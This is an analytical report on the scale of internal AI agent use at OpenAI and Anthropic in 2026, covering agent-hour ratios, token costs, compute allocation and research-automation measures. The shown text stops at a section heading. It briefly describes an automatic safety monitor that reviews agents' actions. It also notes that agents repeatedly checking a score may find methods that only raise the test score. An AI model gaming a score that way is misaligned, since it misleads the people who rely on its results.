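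In Anthropic's research organisations, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express, so a minority of the staff accounted for a large part of the agent time. If a fifth of employees worked in research organisations, they accounted for about 63% of interactive agent-hours, and the ratio for everyone else was 2.75 to one. Research staff can't have been more than about 32% of the total, because their agents alone would have pushed the company's ratio above 6 to one.

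Anthropic's figure of 19 is the closest match to OpenAI's 3.1, since both describe research organisations in August. At face value, each Anthropic researcher had about six times as much agent time. Some of that difference may be real, but OpenAI counts managers and support staff as researchers, and Anthropic may use a narrower definition. The companies may also have different rules for counting waiting time. In the example of the engineer's day above, including short waits raised the total from three agent-hours to five. Different rules could therefore explain part of the gap, but their effect would have to be much larger than in that example to explain all of it.

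### The count of 30,000 agents

In a 17 September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* gives the same number. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives "over 30,000" and does not mention that the count covers only one platform. Agents on Anthropic's other platforms would add to the total.

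To compare this count with the ratios, it helps to convert everything into continuous agents, meaning the number of agents that would produce the same hours if they ran all day, every day. A person on a 40-hour week works 40 of the week's 168 hours, so:

continuous agents = people × agent-hours per human hour × 40 ÷ 168

OpenAI did not state how many people its research organisation employs. If it employs 1,000, then 3.1 agent-workdays per person come to 24,800 agent-hours per workday, equivalent to about 1,030 agents running around the clock that day. The weekly formula gives about 740 because it spreads five workdays of agent time over seven days. The lower figure is right if the 3.1 already includes agents' weekend work, and the higher one is right if it covers only weekdays and agents ran just as much at weekends.

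For Anthropic, 5,300 employees and a ratio of 6 give 1.27 million agent-hours a week, or about 7,600 continuous agents. The 5,300 figure comes from Infobae's report on the prospectus. Inc. Russia puts the workforce at over 3,500, which would lower the result to 5,000 continuous agents. Anthropic was growing fast, so the two headcounts may refer to different dates. All the ratios in the table are on the weekly basis.

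| Group | People | Ratio | Agent-hours per week | Continuous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research organisation | 1,000 (assumed) | 3.1 | 124,000 | 740 |
| Anthropic, all staff, lower headcount | 3,500 | 6 | 840,000 | 5,000 |
| Anthropic, all staff, higher headcount | 5,300 | 6 | 1,272,000 | 7,600 |
| Anthropic research organisations | 1,060 (assumed to be a fifth of staff) | 19 | 805,600 | 4,800 |

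The Anthropic rows cover interactive agents only, and the research row is part of the total for all staff.

### From 7,600 to 30,000

Even the higher estimate from the ratio, 7,600 agents, is about a quarter of the 30,000 that Anthropic reported. The gap is harder to explain because the 7,600 includes agents working for sales and legal staff, while the 30,000 covers only research and engineering on one platform.

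Heavier use by researchers can't close the gap either. Even if all 5,300 employees had the research ratio of 19, the formula would give about 24,000 continuous agents, and most employees don't work in research.

If the platform's count includes autonomous agents, they must explain some of the gap, because the ratio of 6 excludes them. To explain all of it, about 22,400 would have to be running continuously, three times the number of interactive agents. The ratio for all agents would then be about 24 to one. If that ratio was just above one in March, it must have doubled about every five weeks until August. The jump in Anthropic's code per engineer between the second and third quarters implies about the same growth rate, if the jump was real and not the result of a change in definition.

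The time of day could also explain the gap, even without any autonomous agents. The figure of 7,600 spreads agent time evenly over the whole week, including nights and weekends, but interactive agents depend on people, so most of them probably run during working hours. If all of them did, a ratio of 6 would mean six agents per employee during those hours, or 31,800 across 5,300 employees, which is close to 30,000. "At any one time" would normally suggest an average over day and night, but Anthropic might also use it for a typical moment of the working day. Some interactive agents surely keep running into the evening, so the real number in working hours would be below 31,800, though it could still be several times 7,600.

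The platform may also count sessions that are open but idle. Data from Anthropic's safety monitoring allow a rough check. According to Mint, an automatic monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and it analysed more than a billion decisions in August. If 30,000 agents ran for the whole month, they ran for 22.3 million hours and made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That pace seems plausible for agents that run long tests between edits, but slow for agents that are searching through files. The number of agents needed to make a billion decisions depends heavily on how fast a working agent decides:

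| Time between decisions | Agents needed, running all month |
|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 30,000 |
| 40 seconds | 15,000 |
| 20 seconds | 7,500 |

No source gives the pace at which agents made decisions, so the billion decisions could have come from 30,000 active agents or from a much smaller number of busier ones. The check is also weaker because Anthropic hasn't explained what it counts as a decision.

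Working hours and autonomous agents probably account for most of the gap between the two figures. An hourly count of running agents over one week would show how much each contributes. A steep drop every night would mean that most of the agents are interactive, while a level count would mean that most are autonomous. Anthropic has not published such a count, so for now it is safer to treat 30,000 as the number running on a typical working day than as a round-the-clock average.

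### Why an agent-hour is not a human hour

OpenAI describes its 3.1 agent-workdays as a measure "of effort", a phrase its finance chief repeated later in September in an article for the company. Readers could easily misread this as three extra researchers for each one employed. Jungco cautioned that OpenAI's unit does not measure equivalent work, and Diario TI says the same of Anthropic's ratio of 6.

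One reason is speed. An agent can read a long file in seconds, so one agent-hour of work like that replaces several human hours. But if Anthropic made Claude twice as fast, the same work would need fewer agent-hours, and the ratio would fall unless staff gave Claude more to do. Slow tools raise the count. An agent that starts a 40-minute test presumably counts as using a tool for all 40 minutes, even if the model writes nothing.

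Running time also includes work that nobody keeps. Human hours do too, but a researcher has less reason to be careful with an agent's time than with her own, and may give it a task with only a one-in-five chance of working. If all her agents' tasks were like that, and successes and failures took equally long, only about five of her 24.8 daily agent-hours would go to tasks that succeeded. Neither company has published the share of agent time spent on discarded work.

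Agents may also work on the same problem in parallel. In one Anthropic experiment, described by the website Live in the Future, nine agents spent five days looking for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its supervisor. They ran for roughly 800 hours in total, or about 100 eight-hour workdays, so each was active for about three quarters of the time. If a single researcher had spent the week overseeing them, the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays would have been about 20 to one.

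In the experiment, the agents nearly closed a performance gap that most earlier methods had barely narrowed. Each agent started with a different vague prompt pointing to its own line of research, presumably so they would not all try the same thing. Even so, parallel attempts at one problem are probably worth less than the same number of hours spent on nine separate problems, because once one agent has found a good method, the others add much less by finding it too.

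A ratio of agent hours to human hours also doesn't account for skill. It counts an hour of routine debugging the same as an hour spent choosing which experiment to run. If agents can't tell a flawed experiment from a sound one, running twenty of them won't make up for it. On routine work, though, an agent may be at least as good as the person it replaces.

Ideally, an experiment would show how many human hours an agent-hour is worth. In February, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that its new experiment on how AI tools affect software developers gave an unreliable signal. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR also could not reliably measure how long developers spent on each task when they ran several agents at once. A developer who checks on five agents in an hour has no obvious way to divide that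 hour among them.

In a July note on measuring AI research ability, METR (2026) wrote that the size of AI contributions is hard to assess relative to human effort, and that published accounts favour successes. Agent-hour counts include failures too, but don't separate them from successes. If an agent-hour were worth as much as a human hour, 19 agent-hours for each human hour would have given Anthropic's research organisations twenty times the labour of their staff alone. But METR's November analysis put the company's pace of AI development at only about twice that of a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

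OpenAI already collects data that could support a better comparison. For its study of success rates, it sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI could add up these estimates for all successful tasks and compare the total with the hours its staff worked. A task that would take a person four hours would count as four hours, whether the agent finished it in ten minutes or needed six attempts. The total would depend on how accurate the estimates were, and it would have to exclude duplicate solutions to the same task. It would also include tasks that OpenAI would never have paid a person to do. OpenAI has published success rates for tasks of different lengths, but not this total.

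## What internal use costs in tokens and computing power

An agent-hour spent waiting for a test counts the same as one spent reading files, although the model uses almost no computing power while waiting. Token spending separates the two, so it is a better guide to how much computing power agents use. But companies report it in dollars at list price, so it also rises when staff switch to a more expensive model.

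### Spending per researcher at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of tokens a day at list price, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. These figures are what a customer would have paid for the same tokens, although Fortune called them computing costs.

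Agents can reach such sums because the model processes the whole session so far at each step, including earlier files and test results. An agent that takes 200 steps, with an average of 100,000 tokens in its session, processes 20 million tokens even if it writes only a few pages. At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, that session costs $40. Fifteen such sessions in a day, including those run by subagents, would cost $600.

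In January the median researcher spent almost nothing. Willison described OpenAI's chart as showing the median at about $50 a day by April and $150 by June, where it stayed into July before climbing steeply to about $600 in August. The annual figure of $150,000 is therefore a rate OpenAI had only just reached. Someone who spent the median amount each day from January would have used perhaps $15,000 to $20,000 of tokens by mid-August.

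Willison guessed that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may reflect higher prices, since a new flagship model often costs more per token. The timing fits only loosely, because spending was still climbing on 7 August, when OpenAI began requiring Astra to run in higher-security research environments. OpenAI has not said whether this limited Astra's use as a coding agent.

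The median is also a poor guide to total spending, because the heaviest users spend more than ten times as much. OpenAI has not published the average, but it must be at least $940 a day, because 40% of researchers spend at least $600 and another 10% spend at least $7,000, even if the rest spend nothing. It is probably well above that. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary this widely, would have an average of about $3,800 with the same median and 90th percentile.

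Dividing these averages by the 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per day gives a list price of $38 to $150 per agent-hour. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software companies, argued that a finance chief would see the cost of OpenAI's agent time as paying for a second and third shift. At these prices, an eight-hour shift costs roughly $300 to $1,200, or $75,000 to $300,000 over a working year. Many software engineers earn salaries in that range, so the extra shifts are not obviously cheap at customer prices.

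### Anthropic's comparison with its payroll

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the updated prospectus of 2 November, compares the company's internal Claude use with its payroll. According to Rai, the monthly value of that use at list price first exceeded personnel expenses, excluding stock-based compensation, in April 2026. The monthly value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, which works out to doubling about once a month.

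Leaving out stock understates the payroll, perhaps by a lot at a company whose shares had risen so much. But even if stock were worth as much as all other pay, the value of internal use would have passed the total only about a month later.

The value's growth rate matters more than the fact that it reached payroll in April. If the value doubled at a steady pace and only just matched payroll in April, it was about 31 times April's payroll by September. Agent time per human hour seems to have grown more slowly, though the published ratios show only that it rose at least sixfold between March and August. If it didn't rise much more than that, other factors must have added to the value's growth, such as more staff, more tokens per hour or more expensive models.

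Some of the increase may also come from work that no employee supervises. Rai reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to generate and process training data and to automate evaluations and safety audits. These jobs can use enormous numbers of tokens, and if Anthropic counts them, comparing the total with payroll is a less reliable way to estimate how much each employee uses agents.

Price cuts, by contrast, lower the dollar value of the same work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic said its Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. An engineer who switched models and kept doing the same tasks would have lowered the list-price value of her use by about 40%. For staff who switched, the amount of work grew faster than its dollar value.

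### What a dollar at list price costs the company

Claude's list price includes a margin that contributes to training the next model, salaries and profit. Anthropic doesn't pay that margin when its own staff use Claude.

That margin varies a great deal. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. On that basis, internal use that would sell for a dollar costs Anthropic about 15 cents. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on inference compute between August and December 2025, or 67 cents for every dollar of revenue. The ratio for OpenAI's paid tokens is probably lower, because many people use ChatGPT without paying, which adds cost but no revenue.

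The table applies three margins to Anthropic's payroll comparison. It assumes that the list-price value equalled payroll in April and then doubled every month while payroll stayed the same.

| Margin | Cost of $1 at list price | Cost in April as a share of payroll | Month when cost passes payroll | Cost in September as a multiple of April's payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $0.67 | 67% | May | 21 |
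| 50% | $0.50 | 50% | May or June | 16 |
| 85% | $0.15 | 15% | July | 4.7 |

At the 85% margin, which is closest to Anthropic's own, internal use in April cost about a seventh as much as the staff, so the claim that Claude had become more expensive than the employees would have been wrong then. But a cost that doubles every month grows sevenfold in about three months. Even if payroll grew by half between April and September, the computing cost would have been about three times payroll by September.

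All of this assumes that use grew steadily, but Anthropic has given only the total rise from January to September. If use had grown 100-fold by April and 2.5-fold afterwards, its cost in September at an 85% margin would still have been less than 40% of April's payroll. OpenAI's median spending grew fastest in late summer, which makes such early growth at Anthropic less likely, but use may have grown differently at the two companies.

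The margin may also have shrunk over the summer. Anthropic's third-quarter results included $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus (reported in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic rented some of this capacity because its internal use grew, the extra tokens cost more than the first-half average.

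List price overstates what Anthropic spends on internal use, but it may be a fair measure of the revenue Anthropic gives up. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. When a company has to turn away paying work, its own agents use chips that could have earned revenue from customers. That revenue may be close to list price, minus any discounts. Anthropic's willingness to forgo it suggests that its managers believe the internal work is worth more than the lost sales, though they may be mistaken.

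### The internal share of a company's compute

Calculating what fraction of a company's computing power goes to its own agents requires knowing the total and how the company divides it among customers, training, experiments and internal use. Token spending alone isn't enough, and no public source gives the full breakdown for Anthropic or OpenAI.

Anthropic's accounts come closest. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, which Tom's Hardware divided as follows:

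| Use | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | At most $2.38 billion | At most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion (estimate) | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion (estimate) | At least 66% |

The last row includes internal agents, the training of new models and the experiments that lead up to it. Internal agents are only part of it, because Anthropic trained several models in those months, but the accounts are consistent with their being either 1% or 30% of the total. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has not disclosed how it decides the split.

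Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose to about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The nine-month increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* implies about $9.8 billion. Revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $1.70 per dollar of these expenses, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. This ratio would fall if Anthropic gave more of its chips to its own agents, but it would also fall if the company paid more for short-term capacity or trained a larger model. Anthropic certainly did pay more for capacity, so the decline only hints at greater internal use.

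Knowing the dollar value of internal use in any recent month would do much to settle the question. To illustrate the calculation with an invented payroll, suppose Anthropic's personnel expenses, excluding stock, were $100 million in April. The list-price value of internal use would then also have been about $100 million, and at 15 cents on the dollar it would have cost $15 million. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's compute bill, which averaged about $1.85 billion a month in the second quarter. With steady doubling, the list-price value would have reached about $3.15 billion in September and the cost about $470 million, or 14% of the third quarter's average monthly bill of $3.3 billion.

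The 14% depends on the example's assumptions, so it is not an estimate of the real share. It would be 7% if the payroll were half as large, and 28% if each dollar at list price cost 30 cents instead of 15. The example is more useful for showing how the share changes over time. Anthropic's total compute bill nearly doubled between the second and third quarters, while internal use was doubling every month, so the internal share must have risen quickly. Figures from the first half of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to the share in the autumn.

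OpenAI has published even less. It has not published its total compute for August 2026, its average spending per researcher or the size of its research organisation. Assuming 1,000 researchers, spending would be $235 million a year at list price with the minimum average of $940 per researcher a day, or $950 million with the higher average of $3,800. Epoch AI's estimate of $4 billion for OpenAI's inference over five months of 2025 works out to $9.6 billion a year. Researchers' agents would therefore have used between 2% and 10% of that amount, or less if their use were valued at cost instead of list price. This comparison leaves out OpenAI's other teams and sets August 2026 use against 2025 compute, although OpenAI reports that its available compute has grown significantly since then. It suggests that in mid-August the agents of OpenAI's researchers still accounted for a small part of the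 company's inference, unless the research organisation is several times larger than assumed.

### How compute moved at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

The share of compute that internal agents use today would matter less if a company could quickly give them more. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to restrict its own research twice within three weeks, and what it published about those restrictions is unusual evidence of how quickly a company can reallocate compute.

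The 20 July restrictions on the container service that all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning relied on sharply reduced the compute going to it. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute that still went to experiments on Astra-class models was used to test the new safety and security measures.

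The restrictions of 7 August applied only to Astra and followed early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs (the chips that run and train most AI models) allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These three percentages are enough to work out the proportions, which OpenAI did not state. Call the Astra-class allocation before the change A and the allocation to all other classes B. The increase in the other classes was 0.172 × B, and it equalled 85% of the Astra-class fall, or 0.85 × 0.592 × A. B was therefore about 2.9 times A. With the total before the change set to 100, the allocations were:

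| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

About 13% of the GPUs in this part of OpenAI's research moved to other models within a week, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "remains valuable and flexible" and will naturally shift to other research. It added that staff reported finding other uses for compute they could no longer use on restricted work.

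The evidence for quick substitution is good, but it covers a favourable case. The compute stayed within reinforcement learning, where researchers presumably had other experiments ready to run. When the earlier restrictions affected the service that all these experiments shared, researchers could not avoid them by switching models, and the total fell sharply. Allocation also doesn't measure value. A GPU that moves from Astra to an older model still counts as one GPU, even if the researcher had earlier decided that the new experiment was not worth running.

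### Why a customer-serving fleet is harder to redirect

OpenAI's August figures don't show that a company could switch all the chips that serve its customers to running its own agents within a week. The technical obstacles are smaller than they might seem, though. Serving customers and running internal agents are both inference, so the same chips can do either with much the same software. Switching those chips to training would often be harder, because training a large model needs many chips with very fast connections between them.

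The greater obstacle is money. When an OpenAI researcher swaps one experiment for another, revenue stays the same, but if Anthropic had stopped serving customers for the whole third quarter, it would have lost $16.96 billion in revenue. Its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to roughly $17.5 billion, less whatever it saved on fees to sales partners. It would still have owed most of its compute bills. Tom's Hardware lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, and Rijo puts all its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion. Anthropic could cover such losses for a while with the money from its share sale, but customers who had moved to a competitor might not come back.

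A partial shift is much easier, because a company can tighten usage limits, delay a product or run its own agents at night, when fewer customers are working. Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve, so it makes this kind of choice whenever it uses chips internally.

The accounts also suggest that Anthropic uses more compute for its own work than for serving customers. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use together took at least 66%. A company that wanted far more internal agents could free more compute by cutting back on training and experiments than by cutting off its customers, and it would keep its revenue. But the agents would then compete for chips with the experiments they are supposed to run.

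## Which research tasks agents do, and how much direction they need

An agent's running time and token spending don't show how much a person had decided before it started. Anthropic illustrates how this varies by describing how its employees take on harder work as they gain experience. A new engineer gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people choose the goal, such as what a team should build next quarter. The published evidence on agents is strong for specified tasks, mixed for choosing a method and very limited for choosing a goal.

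### Specified tasks

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

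Anthropic cautions in a footnote that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that the company can now train its real models 52 times faster. If the test had started from code that was already ten times faster, the same finished program would have scored only about 5. Engineers have presumably already tuned the code for large training runs, where every percent saves a lot of money, so much less remains to be gained there. The comparison between models is sounder because they all started from the same code, and Mythos Preview's version ran about 17 times faster than Opus 4's. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how large a speedup a researcher could reach in a week.

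Google's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is an earlier system of this kind. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and an evolutionary search builds on the versions that score best. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list it among a dozen benchmarks and experiments with automatic scoring in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They note that its developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. In another experiment on the list, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline.

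Automatic scoring suits agents because people don't have to review the failed attempts. If an agent tries 200 changes and 190 fail, it keeps the ten that worked. It's less clear how much frontier research can be scored this way. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Kirgis and colleagues write that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a well-specified score.

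### Choosing the method

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed on problems of different difficulty. In the most open-ended group, the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these problems rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, which implies a rate of about 26% in late 2025.

In one case from this group, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag behind the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days that Anthropic considers normal. Claude had to find its own method, but the goal was clear and it was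 easy to check whether the crashes had stopped.

Another Claude model classified the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. This rule is fairly strict, but engineers correct only the mistakes they notice, so a session with an undetected error could pass. The mix of problems also changes over time, which Anthropic warns can move the rates in the short term. If engineers learned to pick problems that suit Claude, its success rate would rise without any improvement in the model. But people also tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool, which would lower the rate. Changes in the mix of problems are unlikely to account for most of a 50-point rise.

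Anthropic's 800-hour experiment with nine agents, which tried to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, tested the choice of method on a research problem. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score runs from a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, to a ceiling, the performance of the strong model when it trains on correct answers:

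share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of that gap in roughly a week, which here would mean 64.6% correct. The agents recovered 97%, or 79.4% correct.

The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, ten times what two people put in over a week. But their compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, so a company could easily afford to give agents ten times as many hours as its staff.

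A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that can check a score repeatedly will find whatever raises it, including methods that may work only with the models and data in the test. The human researchers' methods could also have failed to transfer, but the researchers had less opportunity to fit them so closely to the test.

Anthropic called this the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end, but Kirgis and colleagues group it with the automatically scored tasks. Both descriptions have a basis. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents could therefore always measure their progress, which researchers working on an open-ended question often can't do.

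### Judging what to do next

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly by comparing Claude's decisions with those of its researchers. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

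Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

These percentages don't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the set includes only moments when the person had chosen badly. Suppose a researcher and a model each face the same 100 choices between a good direction and a bad one. The researcher picks the good direction 80 times and the model 60 times, and the model is equally reliable whether or not the researcher is right. The model would then pick the good direction in about 12 of the 20 cases the researcher got wrong, even though its judgement is worse overall.

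| | Moments | Model better | Same choice | Model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher chose badly | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Researcher chose well | 80 | 0 | 48 | 32 |
| All moments | 100 | 12 | 56 | 32 |

In the first row, the model wins 60% of the time, close to Mythos Preview's result, but is clearly worse than Mythos Preview overall.

Anthropic acknowledges that the test is not a like-for-like comparison. It ran the same test on 127 other moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how often Mythos Preview would beat the researcher overall, assuming every decision resembles one set or the other. If one decision in ten were a detour, it would win about 24% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's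 decisions were detours.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. But it is only about 17 more wins out of 129, so chance could explain a fair part of it. Anthropic gives a single figure for the strong moments and doesn't say whether newer models did better on them than older ones. If they didn't, the newer models may have learned to suggest something different from the researcher more often, which helps only when the researcher is wrong.

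Choosing a next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing a goal. In all of these sessions, someone had already decided that the problem was worth investigating. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of whether its models choose good research goals, although OpenAI has published some evidence on how often its researchers ask agents to help choose them.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

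In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September it said it had reached this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, with some choice of method. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still decide what the research should aim for, which ideas to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system.

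To find out what its researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the tokens from their coding agents with a task list that Epoch AI published in June. Economists often study automation with O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs down into tasks. But its tasks for computer scientists are too vague to show much about AI research. One of them is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything that an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes more than sixty tasks specific to frontier AI companies, in six phases:

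- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training runs, tests, hardware and the serving of models
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployments and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

In January 2026, agents at OpenAI worked mostly on research and infrastructure code. By August, their use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output tokens.

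That fraction understates how much agents could influence planning, because decisions take few words. An agent might use one paragraph to recommend abandoning a project, then write thousands of lines of code for its replacement. But OpenAI's researchers would surely produce more planning text if they routinely asked agents to draw up and compare research programmes.

As agents have provided more technical help, researchers at OpenAI have asked other teams for less. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts also fell in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over these questions. This troubleshooting has a clear goal and usually a quick test of success, much like fixing the crashing training jobs at Anthropic.

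OpenAI's success rates are harder to reconcile with the idea of an intern that works for days. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and success rates rose between January and July in several groups. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. An agent might also finish such a task much sooner than a person would. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* correctly explains that the hours are the time a person would need, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took them to be how long the agents worked.

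OpenAI's and Anthropic's success rates are not comparable, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person stepped in, while Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no correction. If OpenAI's agents succeeded at 70% of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, they would have succeeded without intervention at fewer than 35%. The share of tasks needing help was measured over six months as a whole, so it may have been lower by July. The number of interventions is also a poor measure of human effort, because one intervention may be anything from a single sentence to an hour of explanation.

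OpenAI says its measurements show it has reached the goal, but the definition includes no success rate and no limit on interventions. A system that completed a few three-day tasks with frequent correction could meet it. The claim is believable under that definition, but it doesn't show that a researcher can hand over several days of work and come back to a finished result. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions. That would go well beyond anything in the published data.

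### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which it introduced on 17 September 2026, is an attempt to rate all of the company's AI research and development on one scale. The scale also comes from Epoch AI, which used it to rate its own task list:

| Level | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text |
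| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

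Anthropic rated its work by examining Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives the starting point as 1% in March. None of the measured work had reached level 5.

At level 4, a person makes the request, corrects the agent's course and approves the output. "Leads" is a misleading word for this, because the person who leads a research project normally decides what it is about. The 26% therefore measures how much of the choice of method people have handed over, and is weak evidence of who chooses the goals.

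Anthropic also reported that AI either collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work. That figure includes the 26% that Claude leads, although Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* presents it all as collaboration. Claude was therefore collaborating under close direction on about two thirds of the work, and less than a tenth was at level 2 or below.

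The jump from under 1% to 26% makes the change look more sudden than it may have been, because the index counts only work that has passed a threshold. Suppose the degree of automation across tasks follows a bell curve. In August, about 90% of the work was above the threshold for level 3 and 26% was above the threshold for level 4, which puts the two thresholds 1.9 standard deviations apart. For the share above the level 4 threshold to rise from 1% to 26%, the whole curve has to move by about 1.7 standard deviations. The average task would then have risen by a little less than one level in six months, which is still fast for a scale with only six levels.

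The result also depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people closely directed 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude would lead 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. News reports of the index refer to a share of "work", which could mean a share of tasks or of hours.

Slack messages and similar records contain only what people chose to write down. If a researcher thought about a problem for two days and then posted a one-line request to Claude, the record would look like level 4 work. But people may also not record routine help from Claude. Repeated ratings under the same rules could still show a trend if staff don't change what they write down. Epoch AI described even its own ratings as quite subjective, and warned that future systems might do research in ways that a list of today's human tasks would miss.

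Anthropic's September post also gives some indication of what the agents research. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D, but about 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. The Business Times reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

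METR's November analysis gives an outside view of research acceleration at Anthropic. But according to Globaia, METR itself says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### An outside test on unpublished papers

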